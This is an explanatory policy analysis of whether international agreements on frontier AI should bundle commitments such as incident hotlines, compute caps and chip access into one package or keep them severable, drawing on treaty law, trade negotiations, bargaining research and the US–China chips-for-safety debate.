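# Bundled and severable commitments in international agreements on frontier AI

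## What it means to bundle or separate treaty commitments

An international agreement usually contains more than one commitment, and the governments negotiating it must decide how closely to tie those commitments together. They can bundle commitments by negotiating, adopting or bringing them into force only as a package. Or they can keep a commitment severable, so that it can take effect or remain in force without the others. Governments negotiating over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, face this choice.

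Suppose two governments have agreed on the terms of an incident hotline, a direct line on which each warns the other when an AI system has done serious damage or seems about to. They have not agreed on a training compute cap, a limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train one AI model, and they may take years to agree or never do so. They can open the hotline now, which gives them a working line while they negotiate the cap, or hold it back until both are settled, which keeps something they both want in the negotiations.

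Governments have options between fully bundling two commitments and fully separating them, because a treaty is made in stages and they can bundle the commitments at one stage and separate them at another.

### The commitments usually discussed for frontier AI

Eight kinds of commitment come up repeatedly in discussions of agreements on frontier AI:

- Incident notification: each government promptly tells the others when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm that could cross borders.
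- Shared testing methods: governments agree on how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, so that a test result from one country means the same thing in another.
- Security of model weights: governments make developers guard against theft of the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model.
- Reporting of large training runs: developers declare any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation.
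- Chip accounting: governments keep track of who owns the advanced chips used for AI, and where the chips are.
- A training compute cap: governments forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation.
- Human control of military decisions: states promise that a person, and never an AI system alone, will take certain decisions, such as the launch of a nuclear weapon.
- Access to chips or benefits: states that accept limits get hardware, use of AI systems or a share of the economic gains in return.

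These commitments require very different things of a government. Two foreign ministries could probably set up a hotline with a few staff and a secure connection. A compute cap would need domestic law and some form of verification, the means by which parties check that others keep their commitments. Some of the eight also depend on one another whatever the negotiators decide, since a cap is hard to check if nobody reports training runs or counts chips. The ties described below are ones that negotiators choose whether to make.

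### How a treaty comes into being

The default rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whether in a single document or several related ones. The number of documents is therefore a poor guide to whether commitments form a package. Governments can put the hotline and the cap in two treaties and make each take effect only when the other does, or put both in one treaty and let the hotline start first.

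After negotiating a draft, the states adopt it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the text. By default, adoption needs the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting is enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not yet oblige any state to carry out the commitments.

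The next step is signature, which most multilateral treaties make subject to ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs on those terms takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. Until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that had signed a compute cap but not ratified it would not yet have to observe the cap. But if it rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying, the other signatories could at least argue that it had broken this duty.

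Ratification is the act by which a state tells the other states that it consents to the treaty's obligations. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and there is generally no deadline. Some agreements skip ratification and use definitive signature, which means a state consents by signing. According to the United Nations guide, most bilateral treaties on routine, less political matters come into force this way. A hotline agreement might count as routine, but a cap on what private companies may train almost certainly would not.

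A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. Negotiators normally write the condition for this into the text, often a number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. Article 25 of the United Nations convention also permits provisional application, which means that states may apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way.

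A state can later withdraw on whatever terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the state needs the consent of all the other parties. Without that consent, it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.

### Four points at which governments can tie commitments

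Governments can first bundle commitments during the talks, by negotiating the hotline and the cap side by side and treating whatever they settle on one as tentative until they settle the other. Trade diplomats call the strict version of this a single undertaking, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) summarizes it as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This slogan combines two rules. Wolfe (2009), in *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor*, describes both a process in which negotiations proceed simultaneously and a requirement that all members accept all the results. Governments could adopt the first rule without the second. For example, working groups on the hotline and the cap could meet in the same week, and governments could still accept one group's work and reject the other's.

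Tying texts together at adoption stops states from choosing among them, because a single decision covers the whole set and a state must take all of it or none. The WTO's *Round Texts and related documents*, a collection of the main papers from its Doha Round of trade talks, describes such a deal as covering about 20 subjects, with one signature per country and no option "to pick and choose". General treaty law also restricts partial acceptance. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree.

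A state can avoid part of a bundled treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state. Article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limits this option. If the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state consented only on condition that all of them apply the whole text, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. An agreement on compute among the handful of states with leading AI companies could well be such a treaty.

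Governments can also tie commitments at entry into force, which is easily confused with tying them at adoption. They may adopt the hotline and the cap on the same day but let them take effect years apart. For example, according to the United Nations guide, states usually adopt an optional protocol, a separate treaty that adds obligations to a main one, on the same day as the main treaty but ratify it independently. Conversely, two governments could finish the hotline treaty this year but specify that it takes effect only once a cap treaty, still unwritten, has entered into force.

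Provisional application is an option between bundling and separating commitments. For example, the hotline chapter of a larger treaty could operate while legislatures debate the chapter on compute. The hotline would be rather fragile, because a state can normally end provisional application for itself just by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty.

The last opportunity concerns performance and termination, or what happens to one commitment when another fails. Suppose the cap and the hotline are both in force in one bilateral treaty, and one government trains a model above the cap. If this is a material breach, such as a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, Article 60 of the United Nations convention entitles the other government to terminate the treaty or suspend it "in whole or in part". That government may close the hotline, or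 it may stop observing the cap and keep the hotline open, which it would probably prefer in a crisis. If the hotline were in a separate treaty, with no clause connecting the two, Article 60 would give no ground for closing it over a breach of the cap.

The right to respond to a breach is narrower when a treaty has more than two parties. The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty if they act unanimously. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party can suspend its own performance only if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes every party's position. Unlike a promise to share testing methods, a compute cap looks like a candidate for that description, since one state's unlimited training could undo the others' reason for holding back.

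Withdrawal is less selective than suspension. Under Article 44, a state that exercises a right to withdraw must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, so a government that wants to drop the cap loses the hotline too. A state that relies on certain other grounds, such as an error or a fundamental change of circumstances, may drop particular clauses alone if the ground concerns only those clauses and three conditions hold: the clauses are separable from the rest of the treaty in their application, they were not an essential basis for the other parties' consent, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust. These conditions are about as close as the law of treaties comes to defining a severable commitment.

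Negotiators can replace most of these defaults with their own clauses. If they write none, the commitments form a package for both acceptance and withdrawal, even if no one intended that.

### Paragraph 47 of the Doha declaration

Governments set several of these ties separately in a 2001 trade declaration. Ministers of the WTO's member states met in Doha that November and launched a new round of negotiations on many subjects at once. In paragraph 47 of their declaration, they made "the conduct, conclusion and entry into force of the outcome of the negotiations" parts of a single undertaking (WTO, 2001). Conduct corresponds to the tie in the talks, conclusion corresponds roughly to the tie at adoption, and entry into force is listed as a separate item.

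Lawyers often add redundant words for safety, so the list alone proves little. The next sentence is better evidence, because it provides that agreements members reach early "may be implemented on a provisional or a definitive basis", without waiting for the rest. Members negotiate such an agreement as part of the package but can conclude it and put it into effect earlier, which negotiators call an early harvest. The ministers therefore kept the conduct of the talks tied together but allowed members to conclude any item that was ready and bring it into force separately.

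Under the paragraph's third sentence, members must still take early agreements into account when they assess the overall balance of the negotiations. A government that made concessions in an early agreement can ask for credit at the end, although the paragraph contains no method for calculating how much. At the start, the ministers exempted improvements to the WTO's dispute settlement rules from the single undertaking, so those talks could finish on their own timetable.

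Provisional application under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention usually covers the period between a finished treaty and its ratification, whereas provisional implementation under paragraph 47 lasts while members are still negotiating remaining subjects, which they may never finish. The permission for early agreements did not remove the need for everyone's assent. When ministers turned to it in December 2011, they spoke of early agreements "based on consensus" (quoted in Kanth 2024, *Trade*).

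Paragraph 47 covers agreements only up to their entry into force and has no rule on breach or withdrawal. Two governments that copied it for AI could negotiate all eight commitments together, open the hotline as soon as its text was ready, and count it as a concession when weighing the final deal. They would still have to decide whether to keep the hotline running if one of them breached the cap.

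### Issues and participants

Bundling concerns which issues must be accepted or rejected together, not how many states must take part. For example, two governments can sign a package of all eight AI commitments, and 150 can join a treaty that covers only incident notification. The Doha ministers dealt with these questions separately. Paragraph 47 ties the subjects of negotiation together, while paragraph 48 settles who may negotiate (all WTO members, plus states that are joining or intend to join) and reserves decisions on the outcome to members.

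Many conditions on entry into force concern only participation, and the United Nations handbook gives a range of examples. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions, and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications or their equivalent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state on an annexed list. The 2006 agreement on tropical timber required 12 producer governments with at least 60 per cent of the votes that an annex allots to producers, and 10 consumer governments that accounted for 60 per cent of world imports. In each case, the whole treaty takes effect only when enough states, or the required ones, have joined, and no commitment in it depends on a different commitment.

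The two matters are easy to confuse because the single undertaking, as Wolfe describes it, sets the strictest requirement on both, with every member accepting every result. They also affect each other. A compute cap may be of little use to any state until all the states able to train the largest models have joined, whereas a hotline needs only two states. If governments put both into one treaty with one condition for entry into force, the hotline cannot begin until every state needed for the cap has joined.

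## How a package makes agreement possible by trading across issues

A commitment that benefits one government often leaves another worse off, and the second government can refuse it. If the two can find another commitment that benefits the second government and leaves the first worse off, they can accept both together and each gain overall. This is the main argument for bundling. Scholars call the technique issue linkage, which means making agreement or compliance on one issue depend on another.

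Governments link issues to pressure each other as well as to trade. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (International Organization, 1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett wrote that most of the well-known cases seemed to involve pressure, with a country using its strong position or veto in one area to try to get its way in another. They added a second rationale from the economic theory of exchange. Just as people trade because they value the same goods differently, nations that value commitments differently can trade them and so complete more agreements that benefit everyone involved.

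Adding an issue does not always help, however. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) used international cases to examine how adding or removing issues affects a negotiation. He found that either move can benefit one side at the other's expense. Either can also create, widen, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

### A worked example

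Suppose state X wants to send inspectors into state Y's data centres, and Y wants to buy advanced AI chips that X refuses to sell. The table uses invented numbers to show how much better or worse off each commitment would leave each state, compared with no agreement. Y might later ask for the third commitment, free use of X's best AI systems.

| Commitment | Value to X | Value to Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
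| Inspection access | +6 | -2 | +4 |
| Chip access | -3 | +5 | +2 |
| Inspection and chips together | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| Free use of X's AI systems | -4 | +1 | -3 |
| All three together | -1 | +4 | +3 |

X would gain 6 from inspection and Y would lose 2, so Y refuses inspection on its own. Y would gain 5 from chip sales and X would lose 3, so X refuses chip sales on their own. They therefore agree on nothing if they negotiate the two issues separately. A package of both would give X a net gain of 6 - 3 = 3 and Y a net gain of 5 - 2 = 3, so both should sign.

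Now Y also asks for free use of X's AI systems. This would make X worse off by 4, more than the 3 it gains from the rest of the package, so X ends up at -1 and rejects the deal. The larger package still has a positive total, and Y could try to save it by compensating X. But Y would have to give X more than 1 for X to accept, which would leave Y with less than the 3 it would have had without the extra request. Both states therefore do better if Y drops the request.

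A request that hurt X somewhat less could get through. If free use lowered X's payoff by only 2, X would still be at +1 and might sign, while Y would be at +4. The total would have fallen from 6 to 5, because X loses more from the extra item than Y gains. So even if everyone signs a package, that doesn't prove that each part was worth having.

Real governments don't score their commitments like this, but they must still compare them. As Sebenius points out, a head of delegation who prefers one package to another is weighing several issues against each other, even if no one writes down the weights. Analysts have applied formal versions of the method to the negotiations over the Panama Canal and base rights in the Philippines.

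The table also assumes that the values can simply be added together, so that selling chips to Y does not change what inspection is worth to X. That could easily be wrong, because with more chips Y would have more to inspect and might become a more dangerous competitor. Sebenius lists unforeseen connections between issues among the things that can upset such calculations, along with unintended complexity, the cost of negotiating and the amount of information negotiators need.

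### When money could replace the trade

States can also win each other's consent with a side payment, which is money or another benefit offered in return for agreeing. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe transfers and issue linkage as probably the two most popular proposals for getting more countries to join an agreement.

In the example, money could replace linkage completely. X could pay Y between 2 and 6 for inspection access, Y could pay X between 3 and 5 for the chips, and both states would gain from each sale. If each payment were 4, the two would cancel out and each state would again finish at +3. The package therefore barters what the states could otherwise sell each other for cash. Unlike the package, the cash sales are severable, since X could buy inspection this year even if the chip talks collapsed. No payment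 would make a separate deal on free use of X's AI systems worthwhile for both states, because X would want at least 4 and Y would pay at most 1.

A cash payment can secure agreement only if the state that loses from the deal regards money as real compensation. A government may well accept cash for lost tariff revenue, but it is less likely to accept it for letting a rival's inspectors into its data centres or for helping a rival's military. The paying government also needs the money and the political support to spend it. A legislature that would approve chip sales to a rival as part of a treaty might refuse to pay that rival directly.

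Chip access already has something like a cash price. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), American rules issued in January 2026 allow some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, if the US government receives a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. The analysis suggests that Beijing could see accepting such terms as letting Washington extract value from China's computing infrastructure and set the rules of the supply chain. Even a plain payment can therefore raise political objections that are separate from the amount paid.

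### Bundles when each side hides its values

The example makes bargaining look easier than it is because the table shows both states how much the other values each issue. In practice, each state knows only its own values, so Y has a reason to exaggerate how much inspections would harm it, and X has a reason to exaggerate how strongly it objects to selling chips. Economists have shown that this kind of private information can prevent trades that would benefit both sides.

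Bundling can help even when money is available. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) gives an example with a buyer, a seller and three items. The buyer values each item at 0.5. The seller's costs are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, so they should trade only the first and third items, for a total gain of 0.2. The buyer knows only that each cost could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and has one chance to make offers.

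If the buyer can offer prices only for single items and does not know the total gain, the best offer is 0.25 for each, and the seller refuses all three. Now suppose that both know the total gain is 0.2 and the buyer may offer prices for combinations. The buyer subtracts 0.2 from the value of each combination and offers the result, which is 0.3 for one item, 0.8 for any two and 1.3 for all three. The seller would lose money on every offer except 0.8 for the first and third items, which exactly covers the cost. If the buyer offered slightly more, the seller would gain by accepting. The two have found the right items to trade without the buyer learning what any single item cost.

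This is a case of a general theorem by Jackson and colleagues. If both sides know the total gain, they agree at once and realize all of it when they can offer bundles, but lose some of it when they can bargain only item by item.

Bochet and colleagues tested the prediction at the University of Valencia with 930 participants, 510 of them in the six main versions of the experiment. Pairs of buyers and sellers bargained by computer over three items, of which about half, on average, were worth trading. They could make any number of offers, but after the first minute there was a 4 per cent chance every ten seconds that the bargaining would end. Only some pairs could offer bundles. Some participants knew nothing about the other side's values, some knew the total gain, and some knew all the values.

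Pairs who knew only the total gain did nearly as well as fully informed pairs, provided they could offer bundles. Without bundles, they did about as badly as pairs who knew nothing, and reached even fewer agreements. More information could also do harm. When there was a lot to gain, people who knew how much was at stake held out longer and used their offers to argue over what counted as a fair share.

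Most participants began with offers on single items and turned to bundles later. The researchers advise against this, because settling the easy items first can make it harder to negotiate the rest as a whole. Their warning deserves serious attention from governments that plan to open a hotline first and discuss a compute cap afterwards, though the experiment differed greatly from diplomacy. The participants were anonymous, could not talk and would never have to live with the results. They also knew the exact total gain, which no government knows for an AI treaty.

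### Groups that negotiate one issue at a time

Older experiments used groups of three or four people, which is closer to a conference of several states. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate three issues, each with five possible settlements. Groups that took the issues one by one were less likely than groups that discussed them as a package to reach agreements that benefited everyone.

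The voting rule made a large difference. Groups that took issues in sequence and decided by majority did significantly worse than groups under every other combination of agenda and voting rule, including those that took issues in sequence but needed unanimity. This is because, under majority rule, two people can settle the first issue against the third, who then cannot trade a concession on it for something later. Most treaty negotiations are closer to unanimity, since a state that dislikes the result can stay out. A sequential agenda may therefore do less damage in diplomacy than the overall comparison suggests.

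An earlier version of the work, *Negotiation in Small Groups* (Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman, 1987), also compared groups whose members had equal and unequal power, and found no sign that equal-power groups earned more in total. In another experiment, reported in *Group negotiation*, Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988) expected to find the agenda effect, with groups that followed an explicit agenda earning less, but the results did not support this.

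*The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation* (Weingart, Bennett and Brett, 1993) reports two studies with groups of four. The studies varied whether a group discussed the issues simultaneously or in sequence, and whether its members set out to cooperate or to do well for themselves. In the first study (sample of 84), simultaneous discussion improved the quality of the outcome and made agreement more likely. A cooperative attitude also improved the outcome.

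In the second study, groups that negotiated all the issues at once exchanged more information and better understood each other's priorities. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from trading, because people can't offer a good swap until they know what the others want. But cooperative groups overcame the limits of discussing issues one at a time by returning each other's concessions, so someone who gave way on the first issue could count on a favour on the second. Governments that trust each other could perhaps do the same with separate treaties, but the United States and China would find it harder.

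Adding issues to a negotiation can make the deal worse. Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, pooled studies of negotiations with different numbers of issues, using 38,063 negotiations to measure joint gains and 21,271 to measure how often people failed to agree. The number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three, but joint gains fell as more were added. The failure rate did not change with the number of issues.

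Frontier AI has at least eight candidate commitments, so the result is a reason for caution about negotiating them all together. It is only a modest reason because the pooled studies used different tasks, and those with many issues may have been harder in other ways. Governments also have specialists to handle the details, whereas most people in a negotiation exercise handle them alone.

### Trade offers in European alliance talks

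Evidence from real diplomacy is harder to get, partly because failed negotiations are easy to miss. Treaty databases contain only the agreements that governments reached. A researcher who found trade clauses in many of them could not tell whether the clauses had helped, since governments might have offered trade just as often in talks that collapsed.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, dealt with this by combining a database of concluded military alliances with failed attempts to form them that he collected. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. He then used matching to compare each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not.

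*Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast's doctoral dissertation, estimates that trade offers made between 1860 and 1945 raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points. That figure could be too high if historians left some trade offers out of their accounts of failed talks. Under modest assumptions about these omissions, the largest possible effect falls to 23 points, which is still substantial.

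Counting the failures solves only part of the selection problem. Governments decide when to offer trade, and they might do so mainly when an alliance is already close, which would make the offer look more effective than it was. Matching can correct for recorded differences, such as the number of states negotiating, but not for how much a foreign minister privately wanted a deal. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid, so the trade estimate also depends on 12 cases at most.

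From 1815 to 1859, by contrast, trade offers were associated with a drop of 51 percentage points in the chance of agreement, although the sample is too small to put much weight on this. Governments may not yet have wanted what was on offer. Freer trade became a normal part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860, and before that many governments suspected that free trade mainly served British interests. A concession can secure agreement only if the other side values it, and what the other side values can change within a few years.

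Potential allies also have a common enemy to bring them together, whereas the states that matter most for a frontier AI agreement are rivals. Either may worry that the other will use a concession against it.

### The sea conventions of 1958 and 1982

Governments have negotiated the law of the sea both in separate pieces and as a package. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958, they adopted four conventions, on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf. A state could join any of them without joining the others, and each took effect after 22 ratifications. The high seas convention took effect first, in 1962, and the fishing convention last, in 1966.

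States chose among the conventions. The Soviet Union joined three but stayed out of the one on fishing. Japan joined only those on the territorial sea and the high seas. The convention on the high seas, which mostly restated existing rules, gained more than 60 parties, while the fishing convention gained fewer than 40. The separate treaties brought a good deal of law into force quite quickly, but different states had accepted different parts of it.

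The conference also left the hardest question open, because none of the four conventions set a maximum width for the territorial sea. A second conference tried to settle this in 1960, together with the closely related question of coastal fishing zones, and failed by a single vote. Many coastal states wanted to control more water, naval powers wanted to keep their freedom to sail through it, and the agenda included little else that the two sides could trade.

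The third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, put nearly all the issues into one convention. Coastal states got a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and economic rights, including fishing rights, out to 200. The United States, the Soviet Union and other naval powers got a right of passage for ships and aircraft through straits that the wider territorial seas would otherwise have closed off. Developing countries got an international authority to control deep seabed mining and a requirement that mining companies share technology. Landlocked states got a right of access to the sea. The convention also banned reservations except where it expressly allowed them, which kept these trades intact.

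Trading across issues seems to have made agreement possible on the width of the territorial sea. Negotiators failed to settle it in 1960 but succeeded once they could trade it against passage and other issues. The comparison does not isolate the effect of trading, because by the 1970s many more states were independent and many had already claimed wider zones on their own.

Seabed mining then had the same effect on the package as the third issue in the worked example. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, mainly because of the mining rules, and most industrial countries declined to ratify it. The convention needed 60 ratifications and did not enter into force until November 1994, almost twelve years after it opened for signature. Developing countries regarded the mining part as their share of the bargain, so negotiators could not simply cut it and rewrote it instead. An agreement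 adopted in July 1994 removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the seabed authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined the convention within about three years.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never joined the convention. In 1983 President Reagan had announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea because they reflected existing international law. The United States has therefore enjoyed much of what naval powers gained from the package without accepting the seabed rules. A package can hold a state to its side of the trade only if states outside it go without the benefits. In an AI agreement, a government could withhold chips from a state that refused inspections, but it could not easily stop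 that state from benefiting from fewer AI accidents.

### Chips for safety

The "chips for safety" proposal now under dispute is close to the two-part package in the table, with the United States as X and China as Y. The United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Much of the disagreement among American commentators is about what numbers to put in the table.

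Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the United States would give up fairly little by selling chips to China. He told *The Wire China* that Washington should consider loosening its controls on chip sales in return for a safety pact, the news site Domino Theory reported in May 2026. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and argued that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. If he is right, the controls are worth trading because they do little for the United States and China resents them.

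Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the same think tank, sees a much greater downside. He thinks China sees US interest in talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI. According to Domino Theory, he told *Politico* that the United States should combine a targeted safety dialogue with tighter controls. A larger lead, in his view, would let the United States work out the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. His approach is closer to using linkage as pressure, which Tollison and Willett saw in most of their well-known cases.

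A further argument for controls is that the values do not add up as they do in the table. The AI company Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out with less safety work, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, selling chips makes the safety pact itself less valuable. Suppose chip sales reduced the value of inspections to X from 6 to 2. X would then end up at 2 - 3 = -1 and should refuse the package, even though the direct cost of the chips had not changed. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well.)

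Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, objected in a Substack reply quoted by Domino Theory that the memo does not explain how deeper work on safety would survive the diplomatic effects of sharper restrictions. He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks harder. His objection also applies to McGuire's plan. Tighter controls may strengthen the United States' position in the talks while making China less willing to hold them or to believe what it hears there. Neither man offers much evidence on the size of these effects.

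How much China values the chips is also uncertain, and the trade depends on it. If chip access were worth less than 2 to Y in the example, it would no longer make up for the inspections. According to Fudan University, Washington had approved H200 purchases by around ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May 2026. Chinese officials worried that the required American testing could allow tampering or hidden access, and Chinese-made chips already accounted for over 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI accelerators in 2025. The Fudan analysis still describes chips as the most practical test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. It predicts that the two governments will discuss them in stages, issue by issue, rather than agree to a single comprehensive relaxation of chip restrictions.

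The American and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Export controls on chips were part of what went wrong, according to Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get the controls lifted. In effect, the United States had come to negotiate on a single issue with a government that wanted to trade across issues.

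Fudan University describes the Geneva exchanges as constructive and says there was no second round because the new Trump administration never put one on the agenda. Both accounts could be true. The United States had refused to bargain over chip controls, so the talks are little evidence of whether such a trade would have worked. That November, the two presidents made one narrow commitment without any easing of chip controls, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

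Singer wants the United States to refuse again to trade chips for safety, and he considers a broad bargain to end AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. In an article timed for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he proposed narrow talks about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He thinks such talks have become possible because China now takes these risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said their results resembled his company's. Singer would still exclude some subjects, such as the specialist biological knowledge that goes into models and the methods each side uses to make models reveal sensitive data.

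In the example, Singer's claim means that China would now gain from some safety commitments by themselves. If so, the United States does not need to offer chips in return, and tying the two together would only put an available agreement at risk. The claim is plausible for shared testing methods, which require little from each government and help it deal with its own companies. It is much less plausible for foreign inspectors in data centres, which Singer does not propose. A government that wants inspections would probably have to offer China something in return, such as chips, equal access to its own data centres or another concession that China values more.

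## How a package delays agreement

If governments tie inspections to chip sales, neither can start until they have agreed on both. They may settle the terms for inspections years before those for chip sales, and the package then delays the inspections. It can also lengthen the talks, because each added item gives some governments a new reason to refuse the rest.

### Waiting for the slowest item

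Suppose governments negotiate six AI commitments in parallel. Each takes two years on average, but some will finish sooner than others, and nobody knows in advance which. Suppose too that the times are independent and exponentially distributed, so the chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long the talks have already lasted.

With six sets of talks running at once, the first success comes after an average of 2/6 of a year, or four months. Five sets of talks then remain, and the next success takes another 2/5 of a year on average. Adding up all six steps gives the average time until the whole set is ready:

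2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 4.9 years

| Items ready | Average time from the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months |
| 2 | 9 months |
| 3 | 1 year 3 months |
| 4 | 1 year 11 months |
| 5 | 2 years 11 months |
| 6 | 4 years 11 months |

If the commitments are severable, the average one can start after two years. In a package, they all start together, after 4.9 years on average, so a typical commitment waits 2.9 years after it has been agreed. Waiting for the last one alone accounts for two of the 4.9 years. There is about a 40 per cent chance that the governments would still be negotiating the package after five years.

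The discussion so far assumes that governments eventually agree on every item, which is optimistic. If each of the six items has an 80 per cent chance of agreement, governments that accept items separately can expect to agree on about five. A package needs all six, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. For the package to have an 80 per cent chance, each item would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

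The model leaves out trades between items, which could make an item more likely to succeed inside the package than outside it. It also ignores correlation between items. Good relations between two governments help all six sets of talks and a spy scandal hurts all six, so the chance that all six succeed is closer to the chance that a single item does. If the six always succeeded or failed together, the package would have an 80 per cent chance of success, and if they also always finished together, it would take only two years.

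A shortage of staff has the opposite effect. In the model, six teams can work at once, but if the same few officials had to do everything at one team's pace, the first item would take two years on average and all six would take twelve. Small countries had this problem in the WTO's Doha Round. *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) reports that the committee in charge advised that, where possible, only one negotiating body should meet at a time, to spare small delegations. Wolfe accepts that negotiating everything at once slows the talks for this reason.

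### Vetoes and hold-up

When every state must accept every part of a package, a state that objects to one part can stop all of it. The more items the package contains, the more likely each state is to object to one. A government that has no objection to an incident hotline could block it because it dislikes the rules on chip accounting. The WTO had 151 members in 2008 and decided by consensus. Wolfe notes that the single undertaking let smaller members get the most out of their vetoes because the others couldn't go ahead without them.

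A state may also block an item it would otherwise accept to gain something on another. This tactic, called hold-up, can delay finished work on both sides. In the Doha Round, some members thought that progress on services depended on how far others would go on agriculture, while others thought the reverse. The European Union insisted that the talks on industrial goods keep to the same timetable as those on agriculture and services, so that it could weigh its gains in one area against its concessions in another.

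It is hard to tell hold-up from a sincere objection, since a government using an item as leverage has a strong incentive to claim that it objects to the item itself. Hold-up can also be reasonable, because a state that concedes the hotline first may have little left to offer in exchange for what it wants.

### Why states bargain longer over lasting deals

A long-lasting agreement gives governments more reason to keep their promises, because a government that cheats risks losing many years of cooperation. It also gives them more reason to delay agreeing. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) showed this with a model in which two states first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then have to enforce it.

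Both states in the model prefer either of two possible deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. State 1 receives x a year from its favourite deal and y from the other one, while state 2 receives 1 - x and 1 - y. Until they agree, the states lose c1 and c2 a year respectively. They discount the future at a rate r, so a low r means that they care a great deal about later years. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is:

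(x - y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 - (x - y)])

The wait grows with the gap between the two deals and shrinks as states lose more from having no agreement. It also grows as the discount rate r falls, because a state that cares about the distant future gains more from winning the better terms and loses less by waiting another month. In one of Fearon's examples, the gap between the deals is 1, each state loses 5 a year without agreement, and r is 10 per cent. The average wait is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If r were 5 per cent, the average wait would be two years.

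The duration of an agreement has a similar effect. Central banks that want to support a currency for a few months have little time to hold out for better terms, whereas governments negotiating an arms control treaty may expect to live with its terms for decades. By this logic, a permanent compute cap should take longer to negotiate than a three-year one, even if both set the same limit.

Fearon's formula can be applied to packages, although he did not analyse them, and the result is less one-sided than that of the six-item model. Suppose two states disagree over the terms of a cap, each loses 1 a year without it, the gap between the deals is 1 and r is 10 per cent. If they negotiate the cap alone, they take an average of five years to agree. Now suppose they hold back several easy commitments, worth 1.5 a year to each state, until they have agreed on the cap. Each then loses 2.5 a year while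 it waits, and the average wait falls to two years. They agree on the cap three years sooner, but get the easy commitments two years later than they could have. Holding back easy items can therefore speed up agreement on a hard one, provided that both states want the easy items and are worse off while they go without them.

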